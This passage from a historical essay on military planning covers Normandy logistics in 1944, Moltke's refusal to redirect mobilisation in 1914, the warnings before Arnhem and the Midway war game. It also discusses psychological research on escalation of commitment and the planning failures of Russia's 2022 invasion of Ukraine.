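| German border near Aachen | D+330 | about D+100 | about 230 days early |

The armies reached the Seine only 11 days ahead of the 90-day forecast, a difference that Ruppenthal says the supply system could have absorbed. But their progress along the way did not follow the schedule. They spent seven weeks near the coast, then broke out at the end of July and covered in 30 days a distance for which planners had allowed 70.

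The slow start kept supply lines short and gave engineers more time to repair Cherbourg, but they could not lay pipelines or repair railways on ground that the Germans still held. Most of that work remained when the armies broke through, so trucks had to carry supplies that would otherwise have gone by rail.

The staff had planned to pause at the Seine for at least a month to build up a base, but Eisenhower judged the enemy beaten and crossed at once. Planners had allowed 240 days for the advance from the Seine to the German border near Aachen, but American troops made it in about three weeks.

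By 4 September the supply services were supporting 16 American divisions 150 miles beyond the Seine. The plan for that date was to support 12 at the river. By mid-September the supply lines were 450 miles long and still began only at Cherbourg and the beaches. Around 12 September, the two leading American armies were receiving about 5,800 tons a day. For October, their army group wanted 650 tons a day for each division and its supporting troops. At that rate, 5,800 tons would fully supply about nine divisions.

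### What the forecast had already settled

Planners had matched the number of trucks, depot units and railway troops to the slower advance they forecast, and those numbers were hard to change in August. Commanders could ignore the forecast's dates, but they couldn't use truck companies that nobody had shipped, so the forecast still limited the armies long after they had advanced beyond it.

Early in June, the planners calculated that port capacity would be just enough, and only if the Allies captured each port on time. Even then, they expected a shortage from October. They had also predicted a shortage of trucks for the slower advance they had planned, and they knew that an unexpectedly fast advance would make both problems worse. Planning had made the assumptions explicit and given an accurate warning, but the Allies had no spare capacity to deliver the petrol they needed.

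The supply services improvised by taking the trucks from three newly arrived divisions, which then could not move, and by neglecting worn-out vehicles. Some units hijacked supplies meant for others. Ruppenthal agrees that it would have been folly to stop at the Seine while the Germans were collapsing. If the Allies made a mistake, they made it earlier, when they planned their transport for a single rate of advance.

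The plan was also wrong about where supplies would come ashore. The Americans had counted on the Brittany ports for nearly 14,000 tons a day by early September, but they had none of that capacity, partly because commanders had sent most of their troops east in August instead of into Brittany. Eisenhower soon gave up on most of the Brittany ports because they were too far behind the front, and looked to Antwerp. He still gave first priority for supplies to Market Garden, the airborne attempt in September to seize a Rhine crossing.

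Some relief came from the south, where the Allies had finally carried out Anvil in August under the name Dragoon. The port of Marseille now had capacity to spare. In late September the armies there could absorb three more divisions at once, and Eisenhower moved a corps of two divisions to them. The previous winter, the Americans had defended Anvil chiefly as a way to draw off German troops, and Montgomery would have cancelled it to free its landing craft, but the operation ended up helping the Allies with supply.

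### How much was material superiority?

The Allies had about 5,000 ships and craft in the invasion fleet and almost complete control of the air and sea. A force that strong can make many mistakes and still succeed. The Navy Department Library's naval history *The NEPTUNE Assaults* says the landings went fundamentally according to plan at sea, and quotes an admiral's remark that this was "not necessarily because it was a good plan".

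The Germans had planned too. They had told their units in the Cotentin to expect airborne landings, and a reserve regiment near Bayeux had often practised the counter-attack it needed to make on 6 June. But before dawn its superiors sent it west to deal with paratroopers who were not there, and it had to march back almost twenty miles and arrived too late. Before the first boats landed, Rundstedt ordered two armoured divisions to prepare or move. Hitler's headquarters stopped them and released them only at four in the afternoon, when the cloud had cleared and Allied aircraft were attacking traffic on the roads.

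Harrison attributes the German failure at Omaha to a lack of reserves and to Allied ships and aircraft, which broke up the counter-attacks and gave the scattered American infantry time to recover. The German 352nd Division lost about 1,200 men, fewer than the Americans it faced, but that was nearly a fifth of its fighting strength, and it had used up its last reserve. The Americans were landing new regiments by the evening. On this evidence, the Allies' superior strength explains much of why they recovered better than the Germans. German confusion over command explains some of the rest.

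It is hard to judge how much the Allies' strength would have achieved without the planning, because much of the planning went into getting that strength to the right coast on the right morning, and nobody attempted the same invasion with the same fleet and less preparation. The closest test came in September 1944. The Allies had more tanks, infantry and aircraft than the Germans in the west, and over a hundred cargo ships lay off France waiting to unload, but most of the front stopped. Stiffer German resistance explains part of the halt, but the Allies also had too few trucks and working ports to get supplies to the troops who needed them.

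## Why do commanders keep to a detailed plan when the evidence turns against it?

The Normandy forecast still limited the armies in August 1944, after everyone had stopped believing its dates, because nobody could use trucks that the planners had not shipped. A commander can also tie himself to a plan by continuing with it despite news that seems to show it is wrong. He may be deceiving himself, but he may also be right, because the news may be false and changing a large plan in a hurry can do more harm than leaving it alone. Anyone who knows the outcome can easily mistake sound judgment for self-deception, or the reverse, so it matters what people knew at the time.

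### Berlin, 1 August 1914

On 1 August 1914 Germany declared war on Russia and ordered mobilisation. Helmuth von Moltke the younger, a nephew of the field marshal, was chief of the General Staff. His staff had decided years before that in a war with Russia, Germany would first attack Russia's ally France. 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions* describes the premise that a powerful offensive would end the war in the west as soon as possible, and that the whole field army could then turn east.

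Late that afternoon Kaiser Wilhelm II sent for Moltke. The German ambassador in London, Prince Lichnowsky, had reported that Britain would guarantee French neutrality if Germany left France alone, and the Kaiser now wanted to march the entire army against Russia. Moltke described the scene in a memorandum that November, which The Spectator's *General von Moltke's Memoirs* (1923) summarises. He told the Kaiser that nobody could suddenly divert an army of a million men, and that it would arrive in the east as "a mere mass of armed men". The Kaiser replied that Moltke's uncle would have given him a different answer. The reply was harsh, since the elder Moltke had also thought that an army could hardly repair a mistake made when it first assembled.

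The Kaiser partly overruled Moltke. He forbade the 16th Division to occupy Luxembourg the next day, though the plan required it, and Germany promised the British government that German troops would not cross the French frontier before 7 p.m. on 3 August. Moltke went back to his room, wept, and refused to sign any orders. At eleven that night the Kaiser called him back. A telegram from King George V had shown that Lichnowsky had mistaken a hypothetical question from the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, for an offer. "Now you can do what you like!" the Kaiser told Moltke, and the advance went ahead.

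The evidence against the plan had therefore lasted about six hours, and it was wrong. Moltke had doubted the report from the start. Sending the whole army east would have left the frontier almost undefended against France, which was also mobilising. His refusal deserves more credit than it usually gets. But he told the Kaiser that the change was impossible, which may have been false, instead of arguing that the report was doubtful.

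### What the railway plan fixed

In Barbara Tuchman's retelling of the scene in *The Guns of August*, quoted by the blog Chicago Boyz (2018), Moltke imagined 11,000 trains, timed to pass at ten-minute intervals, tangled together in ruin. At that interval a line carries 144 trains a day, so 11,000 trains would take 76 days on one line, or a little over six days on twelve lines if nothing went wrong. To send a corps elsewhere, the staff would have had to find free slots on other lines, ramps for unloading the guns and horses, food along the way, and a route for the returning empty trains.

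French fortresses determined the direction of the trains. Moltke's predecessor, Schlieffen, explained the problem in a December 1905 memorandum on war with France (Schlieffen 1905, printed in *The Schlieffen Plan*). The French had fortified their border with Germany from Belfort to Verdun, so he proposed to go round the fortifications through Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. No railways led to the front from which he wanted to attack, so the army would have to leave its trains along a line from Metz to Wesel and march from there, wheeling left through Belgium.

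For political, economic and military reasons, Moltke decided not to invade the Netherlands and instead to send his right wing through the narrow gap around the Belgian fortress of Liège. Schlieffen had been content to have a small force watch Liège, but Moltke's army had to get through the gap, which had few roads, before the French could respond. This left the Kaiser much less time in which he could safely change his mind.

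Moltke had also given up an alternative. The staff had long kept a plan for sending the main army east, but scrapped it in April 1913, according to the index of Annika Mombauer's book on him. When the Kaiser asked for an eastern deployment sixteen months later, Moltke had no current tables for one.

General Hermann von Staab, who headed the staff's railway division, heard about the conversation only after the war. In 1925 he published a book claiming that the change had been possible. According to Tuchman, he said that with notice on 1 August he could have moved four of the seven western armies to the east by the 15th, leaving three to hold off France. His claim has some support, because the armies had barely moved on 1 August. They spent the first days of mobilisation collecting men and horses, and the mass of troops left for the frontier only from about the 6th.

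Nobody tested either man's claim, and both had reputations to protect. Staab had several years to prepare his answer and wanted to defend his division's competence. Moltke wrote after losing his post, and his widow published his papers as *Erinnerungen* (1922) to clear his name. They also disagreed less than it seems. Moltke said he could not send the whole army, and by his own account he told the Kaiser that large forces could go east once the western deployment was complete. Staab claimed only that he could have sent part of it. A good part of the army could probably have gone east, though late and short of supplies. If Staab heard nothing until after the war, Moltke called the change impossible without asking the officer who would have had to carry it out.

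### Was there a single Schlieffen Plan?

Most people call the plan that Moltke defended the Schlieffen Plan. Terence Zuber, a retired US Army officer, has argued since 1999 that there was no such plan. He thinks Schlieffen wrote the 1905 memorandum to argue for a larger army, and that German officers later presented it as a lost recipe for victory so they could blame Moltke for the defeat on the Marne in September 1914. Mombauer, Terence Holmes, Robert Foley and Gerhard Gross have all disputed this. In *Inventing the Schlieffen Plan*, Zuber counts sixteen journal articles and 290 pages of debate, though he is a party to the dispute.

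There is evidence on both sides of the dispute over the memorandum. Schlieffen wanted 33½ corps for the advance on Paris, thirteen of them to encircle the city. This required at least eight new corps that Germany had not formed. He predicted that without more troops the Germans would be too weak to continue, and complained that France drew 995 battalions from 39 million people while Germany drew only 971 from 56 million. This reads like a plea for conscription. But Moltke wrote in November 1914 that Schlieffen had meant to send the right wing through Dutch territory and that he himself had changed the route, so the idea that he had inherited a plan is older than the post-war books. His remark shows only that the two men shared a route through Belgium, not that they shared a plan to surround Paris.

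The answer affects how we interpret the events of 1 August. If Moltke was carrying out a nine-year-old document, the staff had been rigid for years. If Zuber is right, the staff had kept revising its plans and became rigid only when that year's tables were complete and no others existed.

### The cost of undoing arrangements

Moltke's refusal can be explained without any psychology. Suppose a commander hears news that would make a different plan better. Let *p* be the chance that the news is true, *G* the gain from switching if it is, *L* the loss from switching if it is false, and *C* the disruption he suffers either way. He should switch only if

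*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L* + *C*

With invented values of 10 for the gain, 7 for the loss and 3 for the disruption, the commander should switch if the news is at least 59 per cent likely to be true. If his staff has kept an alternative ready, reducing the disruption to 0.5, the threshold drops to 44 per cent, and he can sensibly act on news that is more likely to be false than true. On this view, Moltke was rational to demand strong evidence in August 1914, but he had helped to make that necessary in April 1913.

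The formula leaves out the option of waiting. The Kaiser's order to keep out of Luxembourg, which so upset Moltke, was probably the most sensible thing anyone in Berlin did that evening, because it delayed one division for a few hours while a better report arrived from London.

### The armour near Arnhem

Thirty years later, Montgomery had a week to plan rather than a year. In September 1944 he wanted airborne troops to seize a chain of bridges in the Netherlands, the last of them over the Rhine at Arnhem, while ground troops drove up a single road to join them. *Intelligence Planning for Airborne Operations* (Piper, 1997) quotes a summary of 26 August in which Eisenhower's intelligence staff declared that "the enemy in the West has had it". The first version of the plan, Comet, would have used one airborne division. Its replacement, Market Garden, used three and began on 17 September. It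 failed at Arnhem, where the Germans destroyed most of the British 1st Airborne Division.

Cornelius Ryan's 1974 book *A Bridge Too Far*, and the film of it, made one explanation famous. In their account, a young intelligence officer, Major Brian Urquhart, obtained photographs of German tanks near Arnhem. His commander, General Frederick Browning, dismissed them, and Urquhart was soon on sick leave. The paratroopers then landed close to two SS armoured divisions. Ritchie's *Arnhem* (2024), a study published by the British Ministry of Defence, checks this story against the surviving records and photographs.

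| September 1944 | What the Allies learned | Who knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 | Decrypted signals ordered the 9th and 10th SS Panzer Divisions to refit around Arnhem | Montgomery's headquarters and Second Army | Passed a disguised warning to lower headquarters |
| 7 | A "broken" armoured division with about 50 tanks was probably north of Arnhem | Browning and 1st Airborne Division | General Dempsey of Second Army proposed crossing at Wesel instead |
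| 10 | No single new report | Montgomery and Dempsey | Kept Arnhem but raised the force from one division to three |
| 11–13 | Dutch resistance reports placed troops of the 9th SS in Arnhem | Montgomery's intelligence staff | Rated the reports possible but uncertain |
| 12 | An aircraft photographed tanks in woods north of Arnhem | Urquhart and probably Browning | Made no change |
| 14 | A Dutch report gave exact locations north-east of the town | MI6; Eisenhower's staff was already alarmed by similar reports | Eisenhower's chief of staff, Bedell Smith, proposed a second division at Arnhem; Montgomery refused |

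Accounts differ on whether the First Allied Airborne Army, which commanded the airborne divisions, saw the decrypts. A British anniversary booklet, *Operation Market Garden*, says it did not, while Ritchie says it did but often lacked the other intelligence needed to make sense of them. Both say it knew about the SS corps.

The warning even reached the brigade that was to capture the bridge. Its commander, Brigadier Gerald Lathbury, told an official historian after the war that Browning had mentioned the SS corps while briefing officers for Comet. "I certainly never considered it in my plan," he added.

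### What Ritchie changes in the story

Ritchie first points out that the commanders did respond to the reports. They tripled the airborne force because of the reports, which Urquhart left out of his account. Browning himself had passed on the warning he supposedly suppressed.

The tanks in the photograph were probably not SS tanks either. The picture, which turned up in a Dutch university's collection in 2014, shows Panzer IIIs and early Panzer IVs with short guns, which front-line units had mostly given up. Ritchie thinks they belonged to a training regiment of the Hermann Goering Division that was on its way south. The clearing was empty when a second aircraft photographed it later that day. American paratroopers met tanks of this kind near Son on 17 September, and Allied aircraft knocked out several of them. Nobody has a full list of the regiment's equipment, so the identification is only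 probable. If it is right, a commander who had cancelled the operation because of the photograph would have misread it.

Ritchie also finds that Arnhem had hardly any tanks when the British landed. Most arrived later from Germany or other fronts. The two SS divisions had lost nearly all their tanks but still had experienced troops, half-tracks and training in fighting paratroopers. Around them the Germans assembled trainees, sailors, convalescents and garrison troops, whom local commanders had organised in advance into "alert units" with transport. The Germans did not know where the Allies would land, but their preparations did not depend on the location.

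Other evidence gave Allied staffs better reason to doubt the plan than the tanks did. Air photographs showed soft, ditched fields around the bridge, where gliders could not safely land, and a raised road that the relieving troops would have to use in full view of the north bank. From 5 September they also showed the German 15th Army escaping across the Scheldt estuary. The army brought out 100,000 men in sixteen days, and at least three of its six divisions fought against Market Garden. British intelligence officers noticed the escape, but Ritchie finds no effect on the plan.

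The assessments became more hopeful as the operation approached. On 12 September Lieutenant Colonel Anthony Tasker, the airborne army's head of intelligence, visited Belgium and found that Second Army now shared the optimism of Montgomery's staff. On the 13th a 1st Airborne summary still warned of some 10,000 troops to the north. The next day's edition gave "a more optimistic estimate", on the grounds that every German who could hold a weapon must already be at the front.

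There were respectable reasons for this. No further decrypt had confirmed that the SS corps was at Arnhem, and the Germans were desperate for men on the front line. After the first V-2 rockets hit London on 8 September, the British chiefs of staff had a new reason to want Arnhem, because an advance there might cut off the launching sites. Bedell Smith's extra division would have had to come from the landings farther south, where the ground troops also needed the bridges. Montgomery could have refused for that reason, but Bedell Smith remembered him ridiculing the idea.

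CIA's *The Battle of Arnhem* says that planners dismissed the SS units as badly weakened. Montgomery admitted in his memoirs that he had known the corps was there, but "we were wrong in supposing that it could not fight effectively". So the mistake was about how well the enemy could fight, which the famous photograph could not have shown.

### The dice before Midway

A third example appears in many books on self-deception. In early May 1942 the Japanese navy rehearsed its attack on Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific, in a war game aboard the battleship *Yamato*. In a war game, officers play both sides and umpires decide the results of each action, often with dice. *Midway* (1955), by Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, two officers who took part in the campaign, describes what happened. An umpire's throw gave American land-based bombers nine hits, which sank the Japanese carriers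 *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who ran the game, reduced the hits to three, which saved *Akagi*. *Kaga* stayed sunk, but reappeared in the next stage of the game. In the real battle in June, the Americans sank four Japanese carriers, including *Akagi* and *Kaga*.

The story is weaker evidence than it looks. The nine hits came from dice, and planners can learn very little from a single throw. In the real battle, aircraft from Midway attacked several times on the morning of 4 June without hitting a carrier. Dive bombers from American carriers sank the Japanese carriers. Ugaki was therefore closer to the truth about land-based bombers than the umpire was. He also had an innocent reason to revive a ship, since the officers still had later operations to practise.

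The same book describes a more damaging episode, in which someone asked during the game what the carrier force would do if American carriers appeared on its flank while its aircraft were attacking Midway. The staff answered so vaguely that they seemed to have no plan. Admiral Yamamoto, the fleet's commander, then told the force to keep half its aircraft armed against ships. On 4 June Admiral Nagumo, who commanded the carrier force, had seen no sign of American carriers and began rearming those aircraft for a second attack on the atoll. A scout plane reported enemy ships before his crews had finished. The game had led the Japanese to take a precaution against this danger, but they dropped it a few hours too early. This account comes from participants writing after a defeat, and Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully showed in *Shattered Sword* (2005) that Fuchida is unreliable on other parts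 of the battle.

### Responsibility for a failing choice

Psychologists call putting more into a course of action because it is going badly "escalation of commitment". Barry Staw published the classic experiment in 1976 as *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*. He asked 240 business students to play a company executive. Some chose which of two divisions should get $10 million for research, while the rest read that someone else had chosen. Staw then told some students that the chosen division had since done well and others that it had done badly, and asked them all to split another $20 million between the two divisions.

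Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million. The other groups gave the previously chosen division about $8 million to $9.5 million. Neither bad results alone nor responsibility alone made much difference. Staw concluded that people were justifying their own earlier decision.

The students risked nothing real, and a failing division may need more money. The effect is also unreliable. In *Escalation Bias* (1993), J. Scott Armstrong, Nicole Coviello and Barbara Safranek found little sign of it in marketing decisions, across seven comparisons involving 365 people.

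Staw's result fits part of the Arnhem story. Montgomery defended the objective he had chosen, while Dempsey and Bedell Smith, who had not chosen it, wanted changes. But Dempsey's headquarters later adopted the optimistic view though it had not chosen the objective either, so something else must have influenced its officers, perhaps loyalty or deference. The theory fits Berlin badly, because on 1 August the German plan had not yet produced any results.

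### After the river

In *The Rubicon Theory of War* (2011), Dominic Johnson and Dominic Tierney argue that leaders weigh options until they believe war is imminent, then concentrate on carrying out the decision, pay less attention to whether it was wise, and become overconfident. Their main historical case is the outbreak of war in 1914.

The idea comes from laboratory work by Peter Gollwitzer and others. In a 1989 experiment, Gollwitzer and Ronald Kinney asked some people to weigh a personal decision they had not yet made, and others to plan how to carry out one they had already made. Everyone then judged how much control they had over a light by pressing a button or leaving it alone. The button had no effect on the light, but when the light came on often, the people who had been planning believed more strongly that they controlled it than those who had been weighing a decision.

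The experiment supports the psychology well enough, but its task, which involved a button and a light, was very different from a general staff's work. Moltke fits only half of the theory. He would not reopen the decision on 1 August, but he was hardly overconfident, since in a memorandum dated 28 July he had predicted a war that would destroy the civilisation of almost all Europe for decades. The Kaiser reopened the question within hours of ordering mobilisation, so he at least could still reconsider after deciding. Market Garden fits the theory better, since the staffs adjusted the plan before 10 September and mostly explained away warnings after it. But they also had less time left to change anything, which alone would have made even a perfectly rational staff harder to persuade.

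Escalation and the Rubicon effect are both psychological, though the second may be useful up to a point, since a commander who keeps weighing options during an assault will carry it out badly. The difficulty of undoing arrangements is real whatever the commander feels. But he can also use it as an excuse, and the excuse sounds the same as a good reason, which may be why the three causes are so hard to separate in the record.

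### Firmness and obstinacy

Clausewitz feared the opposite error, that a general would change course with every alarming report. He advised commanders in doubtful cases to keep to their first opinion until a clear conviction forced them to give it up. The advice makes sense if the first opinion came from calm study and the reports come from frightened people.

Keeping to a first judgement is good advice only when the evidence against it is weak. Suppose a commander's original judgement has an 80 per cent chance of being right, and that reports from the field are right six times in ten. One contrary report should lower his confidence to 73 per cent. After three, it should be 54 per cent, and he should still keep to his judgement. The fourth should lower it to 44 per cent and change his mind. This assumes the reports are independent; if all four repeat one rumour, they count as a single report.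 But one contrary report from a source that is right 95 times in 100 should cut his confidence from 80 to 17 per cent.

Clausewitz also warned that firmness can turn into obstinacy, which he attributed to the will. The obstinate man resists a better argument because he dislikes giving way. This description is convincing but of little help to a commander, who will usually feel that he is being firm.

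A commander has better checks than his own feelings. He can write down what would make him stop before the reports come in. Eisenhower in effect did this in June 1944, when he made the invasion depend on flying weather, and he postponed it. A commander can also ask someone who did not make the original choice, as Staw's results suggest, or ask those who would carry out a change how long it would take, which Moltke apparently did not do. These checks can fail, since a stopping rule may be based on the wrong danger, and an outsider may be timid because he has not understood the plan.

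At Arnhem, a stopping rule based on the presence of German armour would have worked badly. Montgomery's staff had good evidence from decrypts and the Dutch that an SS corps was nearby, but the corps turned out to have few tanks. A rule based on how many German troops of any kind could reach the bridges within a day would have been more useful. The intelligence was not good enough for a precise figure, but on 6 September officers at 1st Airborne made a fair estimate that they might meet the equivalent of a division between Arnhem and Nijmegen. Eight days later, their successors left this estimate out of their summary because of an argument about where the German troops ought to be.

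## What happened in 2022 when Russian troops received a plan they had not prepared for?

On 24 February 2022, Russia invaded Ukraine with a detailed plan that most of its officers had never seen. A small group had drawn it up in secret, and most units had a day or less to prepare their part. In Berlin in 1914 and before Arnhem, by contrast, commanders defended plans that their own staffs had worked on.

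The fullest account of the plan is *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Two of its four authors took part in Ukraine's wartime decisions. The four worked from captured Russian orders and from Ukrainian General Staff data that they mostly could not publish, and they ask readers to treat the report as testimony. That testimony comes from one side, though some Russian documents support it. The New York Times obtained logbooks, timetables and orders from two Russian formations. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, thought these supported its view that faulty assumptions had undermined the invasion, according to The Kyiv Independent's *ISW* (2022).

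### Ten days

The plan gave the army ten days to break organised resistance. According to a captured timetable, the 1st Guards Tank Army would be hunting "individual scattered units" by the tenth day. Russia's special services would then run the occupation, and Russia would annex Ukraine by August. Kyiv was supposed to fall sooner. The Modern War Institute's *Urban Warfare Project Case Study 12 Battle of Kyiv*, a West Point study based partly on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and officials, says the Russians expected to install a new government within two or three days.

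The planners assumed that speed would make any foreign response irrelevant, and that pro-Russian Ukrainians would speak up once the country's leaders were gone. They expected control of heating, electricity and money to keep everyone else quiet. The FSB, Russia's security service, had surveys showing a largely apathetic public. The planners also assumed their army would win any battles, and that Ukraine could raise only 40,000 more troops. That estimate made sense only if the war ended before Ukraine could mobilise.

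Zabrodskyi and colleagues think the plan could have worked if the army had carried it out competently. In their view, the FSB's misreading of Ukrainian society did less harm than the planners' failure to ask what would happen if an assumption proved wrong. The plan had no alternative courses of action and no points at which commanders would decide whether to change it.

Stratagem's *The Kremlin's gamble* argues that Russian leaders did not underestimate the Ukrainians and were knowingly gambling. It points out that only four weeks after the invasion began, a Russian general announced a shift of effort from Kyiv to Donbas, the eastern region where Ukraine had been fighting Russian-backed forces since 2014. The shift suggests that someone in Moscow could recognise a failure. But leaders who knew they were gambling would have had more reason than most to prepare for losing, and the captured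 orders contain no such preparation.

### Keeping the secret

Even deputy heads of branches in the Russian General Staff learned of the invasion only days beforehand. razomua.media's *The Guardian and the CIA* reports that it was also kept secret from the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov. The FSB played war games with airborne detachments that were to kill or capture prominent Ukrainians, but the tank crews who had to reach those detachments had no such practice.

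Russia's secrecy misled Ukrainian intelligence, which expected the main attack in Donbas until days before the invasion. Its officers thought the Russian force north of Kyiv was too small to take the city. They had also watched and listened to the troops around Gomel, in Belarus, who did not believe they were going to war and were not preparing for one because their own commanders had deceived them. Ukraine kept about half of its combat brigades in Donbas and put no major formation on the road from Gomel to Kyiv.

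Zabrodskyi and colleagues say this gave Russia a 12-to-1 numerical advantage north of the capital. The Modern War Institute's figures are compatible with that ratio, with about 50,000 Russians on both sides of the river Dnipro facing 3,000 to 5,000 regular soldiers. But the institute also cites an estimate of up to 18,000 defenders in all, most of them poorly armed volunteers and territorial troops. With 18,000 defenders, Russia's advantage falls to less than three to one.

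A little arithmetic shows why the planners feared telling more people. Russia invaded with 136 battalion tactical groups, which are battalions reinforced with artillery and other support. Suppose it had told all 136 commanders a week earlier, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of letting the secret out. The chance of keeping it would have been

0.99¹³⁶ ≈ 0.25

If each chance had been one in a thousand, it would have been 87 per cent. Nobody knows the true rate, so a planner could defend either choice.

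Commanders can also hide the target of an attack without hiding that there will be fighting. The Allies rehearsed the Normandy landings for months while misleading the Germans about where they would land. Russia could have issued full loads of ammunition and current maps for a supposed exercise, and practised advancing against resistance. Western intelligence might have noticed, but it already knew a great deal. In January, CIA director William Burns had told Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, that Russia planned to seize the airport at Hostomel.

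### The airport

Hostomel Airport, just outside Kyiv, has a runway long enough for large cargo aircraft. Russia planned to land paratroopers by helicopter to hold the airport while transport planes brought in more battalions. *The Battle of Hostomel Airport* (Collins, Kofman and Spencer, 2023) calls the fight a decisive event in the war, though it lasted less than 36 hours.

On the first morning, about 34 helicopters flew in from Belarus with 200 to 300 airborne soldiers. Russia had fired four cruise missiles at the base, but none did useful damage. *On the Front Lines of Kyiv* (Areh, 2026), which draws on 37 respondents but no Russian sources, describes two transport helicopters trying to land straight on the runway, as if their crews expected nobody to shoot. Between 120 and 200 Ukrainians, many of them conscripts, defended the airport. With two anti-aircraft guns and some shoulder-fired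 missiles, they helped bring down about six helicopters before they ran short of ammunition and withdrew. By one in the afternoon, the Russians held most of the airport.

The paratroopers' reinforcements never landed. The Modern War Institute puts them at up to 4,000 men in 41 aircraft, while Ukrainian intelligence reported 18 aircraft. It is unclear whether Russia recalled them because of the damaged runway, the helicopter losses or the delay. The paratroopers were left without tanks or artillery.

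Zabrodskyi and colleagues wrote that a Ukrainian counter-attack then cleared the Russians from the airfield, but Areh later wrote that Ukrainian special forces retook only parts of the airport and that the Russians fell back into a wood. Ukrainian guns and aircraft wrecked the runway. The Ukrainians pulled out as an armoured column from Belarus approached. By the second day Russia held the airport, but transport planes could not land there. Late orders probably explain little of this, since some airborne troops had rehearsed. The assault depended on weak resistance and a usable runway, and Russia had no substitute for either.

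### The road from Belarus

The ground troops drove towards Kyiv in columns arranged for travel rather than combat, with orders to bypass any resistance. Many soldiers reached towns with unloaded weapons. They were short of fuel and food, and some of their maps were so old that whole towns were missing. When units stopped to ask residents where they were, someone would report their position and Ukrainian artillery would fire on it. By the time orders reached the battalions, they gave little more than a place and a time, so officers who could not carry them out had no stated purpose to guide them.

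Russian units had not had time to exchange encryption keys, so some took mobile phones from local people, and the Ukrainians listened in. For most of March, only 10 to 20 per cent of the radio traffic between brigades and battalions was about managing the fighting, while most of it was about where units were.

Russian columns still reached the Irpin, a small river west of Kyiv, quickly because hardly anyone stood in their way. But they carried supplies for only three or four days and had no plan for what to do if Kyiv held out longer. On 27 February a tightly packed column drove into Bucha, a suburb north-west of the city. A missile hit the first vehicle and a volunteer's rocket-propelled grenade hit the last, and within twenty minutes artillery had destroyed most of those between them, about fifty in all. Over the next three weeks the Russians made small, uncoordinated attempts to cross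 the Irpin, often over pontoon bridges that Ukrainian gunners soon destroyed. By 2 April they had withdrawn.

Late notice of the plan explains Russian failures less well as the war went on. By 9 March every Russian soldier near Kyiv knew he was at war, yet that evening a tank column approached Brovary, east of the city, bunched together like the earlier column at Bucha, and drove into the same kind of ambush. Poor training and leadership are more likely causes of this failure than late notice.

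### Kyiv's defenders

Ukraine had prepared best for the opening missile strikes. It began dispersing ammunition a week before the invasion and moved aircraft and air-defence units shortly before it. In the first 48 hours Russia struck about 75 per cent of Ukraine's fixed air-defence sites but only about 10 per cent of the mobile ones. However, the moves left many surviving units unable to coordinate for a day. In this first phase Ukraine shot down only 12 to 18 per cent of Russian cruise missiles, compared with 40 to 60 per cent later.

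Ukraine had also rebuilt its artillery after 2014. Zabrodskyi and colleagues credit the massed fire of two artillery brigades near Kyiv, more than Western anti-tank missiles, with stopping the Russian advance.

The ground defence of Kyiv was prepared nearly as late as the attack. The 72nd Mechanized Brigade briefed its plan only on 17 or 18 February, and expected any attack to come from east of the Dnipro. The General Staff ordered troops to move towards the threatened roads about seven hours before the invasion. When it began, the battalion assigned to hold the western side was still in barracks 85 kilometres to the south. One of its companies arrived with fewer than thirty soldiers and no rifles. The truck carrying the rifles had broken down, and the soldiers got them at midnight. Engineers destroyed few if any bridges on the first day. A bridge at Moshchun was still standing and unguarded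 when Russian vehicles crossed it on 27 February.

The warning had led to very little preparation at Hostomel. The National Guard's trained troops had left for Donbas in December. According to Ukraine's security service, the airport's managers had refused to let the Guard in to prepare defences.

Volunteers filled many of the gaps. Military academies formed battalions from their cadets and teachers, and in Kyiv the army and police reportedly handed out 25,000 rifles. Civilian engineers finished Delta, a system begun before the war that put reports from cameras, drones and residents on one map. A businessman who knew the land north-west of the city from running off-road races there persuaded the commander of the defence, General Oleksandr Syrskyi, that breaching the Kozarovychi dam would flood the Irpin valley. The businessman's stepfather, two of his employees and an army engineer blew up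 the dam with almost a tonne of explosives. The river, which had been ten to twenty metres wide, became a lake more than 400 metres across in places.

Ukraine had a sound plan for the south but did not carry it out. The national defence plan called for major units to cover the approach from Crimea, but none were there. Investigators were still looking into why when Zabrodskyi and colleagues wrote. The Russians took Melitopol and Kherson with very little fighting. When Ukraine sent troops north to defend Kyiv, it had even fewer left to hold the coast.

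### What caused the failure?

Most Russian units received their orders late, but they did not all fare alike.

| Russian force | Resistance expected | Resistance met | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns towards Kyiv | Light | Heavy | Stalled, then withdrew |
| Advance from Crimea to Melitopol and Kherson | Light | Very little | Went as planned |
| Attack on Mariupol | Heavy | Heavy | Took the city after a siege, with heavy losses |
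| Special forces entering Kharkiv | Light | Heavy | Destroyed before other units reached them |

Late orders did little visible harm where nobody fought back. Near Kyiv, the same lack of preparation was disastrous because the Russians had also wrongly assumed they would meet little resistance. At Mariupol they expected a hard fight, and their officers knew the aim was to take the city. They adapted by forming assault groups of tanks and infantry. They also had heavy bombers and a surrounded enemy, so the comparison with Kyiv is only suggestive. The men at Kharkiv were better prepared than the units behind them, but this didn't help them once they were cut off.

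Sharing the plan more widely might not have corrected the forecast of victory, since outsiders not bound by Russia's internal secrecy made much the same mistake. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine War* finds that leading outside experts misjudged both armies badly and with great confidence. A Guardian investigation, reprinted in the Taipei Times (2026), reports that the CIA and Britain's MI6 foresaw the invasion but also assumed a swift Russian takeover.

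Low manning and poor organisation would have hurt the Russians even with more notice. To form a battalion tactical group, a brigade collected its best available men and equipment, and about half of the men, commanders included, had barely met before. Headquarters treated the groups as interchangeable, though in April one in the east had about 400 men and six tanks while another nearby had 800 men and fourteen tanks. Ukraine was short of soldiers too, but the company that reached the Irpin with fewer than thirty had seventy a day later, because reservists and volunteers were joining.

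CSIS's *Russia’s Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine* lists poor planning, logistics and low readiness as separate causes, but at Kyiv they overlapped. Some units lacked fuel and food because they had no time to collect them, and the columns carried only a few days' supplies because the planners expected a short campaign. RUSI's *The Intellectual Failures Behind Russia’s Bungled Invasion* points to a weakness in basic skills such as logistical planning. That may be right, but from April the same army consistently supplied its offensive in Donbas, once it had repaired railways close to the front.

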